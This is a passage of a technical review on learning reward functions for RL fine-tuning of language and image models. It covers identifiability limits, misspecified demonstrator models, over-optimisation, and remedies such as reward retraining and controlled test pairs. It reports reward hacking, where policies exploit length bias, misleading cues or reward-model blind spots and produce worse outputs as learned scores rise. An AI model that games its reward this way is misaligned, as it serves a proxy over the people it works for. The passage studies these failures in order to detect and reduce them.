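| Samples from a policy with an entropy bonus | A constant for each prompt, and the division among tokens |
| Noisy comparisons of answers, including across prompts | One constant for all prompts, and the division among tokens |
| Exact scores for whole answers | The division among tokens |
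| Noisy comparisons of text fragments of any length | Nothing |

Most preference datasets only compare answers to the same prompt, so they also leave a constant for each prompt open.

Noise in people's choices makes comparisons more informative about the size of the gap between two answers' rewards. If people prefer one answer 73% of the time, the gap is about 1 under the Bradley–Terry model. If they prefer it every time, the comparisons don't determine the size of the gap, and the best policy under a KL penalty depends on that size.

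Skalse and colleagues also proved that combining two kinds of data reduces the ambiguity if each determines something the other does not. But most kinds leave similar things undetermined, so collecting more kinds may help less than one would hope.

Another of their results is discouraging for robotics. If rewards can depend on the next state, a reward learned under one set of transition rules may be almost arbitrary wherever the rules change. Plain text and image generation don't have this problem because their transitions are known and fixed. The problem does arise when a language model searches the web or runs programs, since nobody knows exactly how the outside world will respond.

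### Wrong models of the demonstrator

Methods that learn rewards from experts' behaviour assume a rule linking what the experts want to what they do, and that rule is never exactly right. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines which mistakes in the rule still lead to a usable reward. A method that assumes experts always act optimally tolerates no mistakes. A method that assumes Boltzmann rationality, where better actions are exponentially more likely, still finds a reward with the correct optimal policies if the experts take the best actions most often and all others sometimes. A method that assumes the maximum-entropy model is guaranteed to rank policies correctly only if its sole mistake is the weight of the entropy bonus.

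When a whole answer counts as one action and the reference model is uniform, the maximum-entropy and Boltzmann models are the same, so the more favourable result applies. With any other reference model, the highest reward goes to the answer whose share of the experts' answers is largest relative to its probability under the reference model, which may not be the experts' most common answer.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured how large the errors can be using a distance between rewards called STARC. It removes shaping and other changes that don't affect how a reward ranks policies, then scales both rewards to the same size. A distance of 0 means that the two rewards rank all policies identically, and opposite rewards have a distance of 1. They proved that, under the usual models of behaviour, demonstrators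 who act almost identically can have rewards that are almost as far apart as possible.

For example, suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability and $\beta=1$. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 make the first answer 50.5% likely, and the opposite rewards make it 49.5% likely. Telling these policies apart would take tens of thousands of demonstrations. But a policy trained on the wrong reward loses at most 0.02 of true reward. STARC does not reflect how small this loss is, because it is insensitive to scale. The error matters if the experts care much more about the difference than their nearly even choices suggest.

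Even a small mistake in the discount can also cause a large error. Suppose shaping takes 10 points off the last token of every answer. At $\gamma=1$ this doesn't affect the policy, because every answer loses the same 10 points. At $\gamma=0.99$ a 10-token answer loses 9.1 points and a 100-token answer only 3.7, so the policy learns to write longer answers. Sun and van der Schaar describe a discount below 1 as a way to favour concise answers, but with this learned reward it would do the opposite. For text, developers choose the discount themselves, so they can avoid the problem by using the same value to infer the reward and to train on it.

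These worst-case results don't show how large the errors usually are. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of human behaviour led to large errors, but better models reduced them. Skalse and Abate also point out that a reward used only for imitation doesn't have to match the demonstrator's real intentions. The match matters more when developers want a model to do better than its demonstrators.

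### Separating goals from biases

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers what happens if nobody knows how the demonstrator's behaviour depends on their goals. It describes a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, $p(R)$. With a suitable planner, any reward can explain any behaviour. For example, a writer who misspells 2% of words may want correct spelling and type carelessly, may want 2% of the words misspelled and type flawlessly, or may want every word misspelled and fail 98% of the time.

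Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. In any reasonable programming language, three absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible:

- the person wants nothing and would behave this way whatever the reward;
- the person wants to do exactly what they do, and does it perfectly;
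- the person wants to avoid doing what they do, and always picks the worst option.

Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner pursue the opposite of any reward also adds almost nothing to the program's length. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposites. The claim that a realistic account of human biases needs a longer program is less certain, because it rests on qualitative arguments.

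The argument applies to text and images as much as to robots. It also applies when people are asked to compare outputs, because someone who picks the longer answer may value the detail or may just be impressed by the length.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that inferring goals is hopeless. People often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone, and designers can build such assumptions into a learning method. The supervised method of Schwarzer and colleagues gets them from tasks with known rewards. A pretrained language model may also supply some of them, since its training text contains a great deal about what people regard as a mistake. However, the false assumptions it has learned would then affect the reward too.

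### New prompts, new reference models and misleading cues

Even under the right assumptions, a real dataset covers few prompts. On all others, the reward depends on how the network generalises.

It also depends on the reference model. Suppose a developer fits the reward in the three-answer example, then fine-tunes the model on the same demonstrations until it matches the experts. If RL now starts from the fine-tuned model, with the old reward and the same $\beta$, the probabilities move from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. This counts the demonstrations twice, because the old reward still includes the correction that fine-tuning has already made.

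Training data can also fail to separate quality from features that happen to accompany it. Suppose every complete answer in the training data is long and every incomplete one is short. A reward of 2 for completeness fits these data, but so does a reward of 2 for length, or 1 for each. If the learned reward includes length, padding an incomplete answer raises its score. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes this length bias as a commonly reported form of over-optimisation. Similarly, a critic trained to tell human text from model text can reward style or other signs of human authorship, depending on the negative examples used in training.

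### How optimisation magnifies errors

RL makes high-scoring outputs more common, including those that score highly by mistake. Over-optimisation means raising the learned reward so far that true quality stops improving or falls.

If RL reuses the rewards from the three-answer example, which were fitted with $\beta=1$, but with a different $\beta$, the best policy has the same form as in self-play fine-tuning. Each reference probability is multiplied by the ratio of the experts' share to that probability, raised to the power $1/\beta$, and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. With $\beta=0.5$ the ratios are squared, and the probabilities again become 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, which are further from the reference than the experts' shares are. With $\beta=0.1$ the policy gives answer A more than 99.9% of the time. The policy is then more reliable than the experts if A is correct, but if A is a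 common misconception, it repeats the misconception more often than they do.

An error that experts rarely make can become the policy's most common answer. Suppose the experts give a good answer 90% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time, while the reference model gives the bad one only 1% of the time. The ratio of expert to reference probability is then 10 for the bad answer and 0.91 for the good one. With $\beta=1$ the policy copies the experts, but with $\beta=0.5$ it gives the bad answer 55% of the time.

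An example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how quality can rise before it falls. A model produces three outputs with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The learned reward gives 60% weight to acceptability and 40% to a misleading cue. If the cue scores 1 in the third output and 0 in the others, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst output has the highest reward.

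| | Share of the worst output | Average learned reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| $\beta=0.1$ | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| $\beta=0.05$ | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| $\beta=0.02$ | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

At first the policy mainly replaces the mediocre output with the best one, but later it replaces the best one with the output that exploits the cue. The learned reward rises throughout, so it cannot be used to detect the change.

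### Measurements on text

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern in language models in 2023. To avoid constant human labelling, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained a smaller reward model on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then used the gold model's scores to check whether RL on the smaller model's scores had improved the answers. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), they found that larger reward models and more data reduced over-optimisation but did not remove it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that over-optimisation also occurs with DPO and when a reward model only picks among finished samples, and that it can begin before training has completed one pass through the data.

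Wolf and colleagues used the same design with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 410-million-parameter policy and reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters. After a single round of reward learning and RL, the gold score fell sharply to below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. For a 200-token answer, a divergence of 200 means each token is typically about 2.7 times as probable as before RL.

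These models are tiny by current standards, and the gold model only approximates human judgement. The exact threshold is therefore unlikely to carry over to larger systems.

### Measurements on images

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro with several rewards and tracked scores that were not part of the training. Training with HPS, a model of human preferences, oversaturated the colours and made the images match the prompts less well. A reward from an object detector made the requested objects easier to find, but the scenes became simpler and scored lower on aesthetics. Combining the two rewards helped only partly. Under every reward, the generator produced malformed objects, such as duplicated limbs or a human body with a bear's head.

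The researchers then tested whether reward models detect such faults. They collected 202 pairs of images, each with one well-formed and one malformed image for the same prompt. HPS scored the well-formed image higher in 108 pairs, barely better than guessing. A widely used aesthetic score was higher for the malformed image in 118 pairs. The object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. These rewards therefore gave RL little signal against malformed objects.

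*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking as scores rising while people judge the images worse. Hong and colleagues' evidence for this is mainly automatic scores and example images. On WISE, a benchmark that measures agreement with the prompt, realism and looks, every trained model beat the original on all three, so the generator had evidently learned something useful from the rewards as well as the faults.

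Diffusion models have similar problems. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) describes repeated structures and exaggerated local patterns after RL, and *PAST* (2026) calls the problem unresolved.

### Remedies and their measured effects

Good experimental evidence supports retraining the reward on the policy's latest outputs. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds, each with new comparisons of the current policy's answers to 1,000 prompts. Retraining prevented the collapse at high KL divergence. Training on all the comparisons collected so far worked best, but methods that kept the amount of data constant also prevented the collapse, so the benefit did not come only from more data. Gains levelled off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained.

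Starting each round of RL from the fine-tuned model was the most reliable choice. When RL continued from the previous round's policy, it could not undo earlier damage, and the average gold score stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds. Adversarial methods such as RARO don't restart, but they update the critic much more often, which may give the policy less time to exploit the critic's errors.

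Ensembles gave mixed results. With the smallest reward models, averaging the rewards from successive rounds was no better than using the latest one. With 160-million-parameter reward models, taking the average or the lowest reward nearly matched training on all the data by the fourth round. An ensemble can catch an error only if its members disagree about it, so if they all learned to favour long answers, their average will too.

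A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it doesn't correct the direction of movement. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments $\beta$ was 0.0001, so a divergence of 200 reduced the reward by only 0.02, too little to prevent the collapse. Stronger penalties can make a large difference: DPO's speech errors rose sharply at a smaller $\beta$. The best value depends on how accurate the reward is. In the example with the misleading cue, $\beta=0.1$ gives better outputs than $\beta=0.02$, but only a separate measurement of acceptability shows this.

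Developers can also correct a known fault directly. Hong and colleagues wrote a prompt that asks a vision-language model whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts, and refined it automatically using about 200 example images. They used the probability of the answer "no" as an additional reward, which preferred the unflawed image in 161 of the 202 pairs. Adding it to HPS raised realism on WISE from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered the score for looks from 0.61 to 0.55. For text, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) lists methods that separate exploitable features from the rest of the reward, and ODIN does this for length. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias redirects optimisation towards others, so a policy that can no longer gain from length may exploit something else.

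Combining different kinds of data helps most when their errors differ. The preference model and the object detector partly offset each other's biases towards bright colours and simple scenes. Neither could reliably detect malformed bodies, so these remained when the two were combined.

### Testing a reward without a true one

The easiest way to test a learned reward is to measure its accuracy on held-out comparisons, but the outputs in these usually come from the same models as the training data, and RL changes the outputs the policy produces. A better test is to train a policy with the reward, collect outputs at several stages, and have people compare them with the original model's. If the learned reward keeps rising after people have stopped preferring the newer outputs, training has gone too far.

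Averages can hide differences between learned and gold scores. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions and found that they moved apart again at high KL divergence, even in later rounds, when the averages were closer. Errors among the highest-scoring outputs matter most, because RL makes those outputs more common. A small sample of human judgements is therefore best used mainly on them.

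Controlled pairs can reveal particular faults in a reward function. The pairs of sound and malformed images are one example. For text, one could pad an answer without adding information, rewrite it in another style, or insert a factual error. A good reward should not rise with the padding, should barely change with the style, and should fall clearly after the error.

Another test is to train several rewards on the same data from different random starting points. Their raw scores may differ without real disagreement, so one should first subtract each reward's average for the prompt and put the rewards on the same scale, as STARC does. If the rewards then rank new answers differently, the data don't determine which answer is better. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the rewards may share a mistake.

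*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also recommends adversarial prompts and calibration checks. If a Bradley–Terry reward is well calibrated, people prefer the higher-scoring of two answers about 73% of the time when their rewards differ by 1. Developers need to repeat this check as RL proceeds, because a reward well calibrated on the starting model's answers may be badly overconfident on answers the policy later learns to write.
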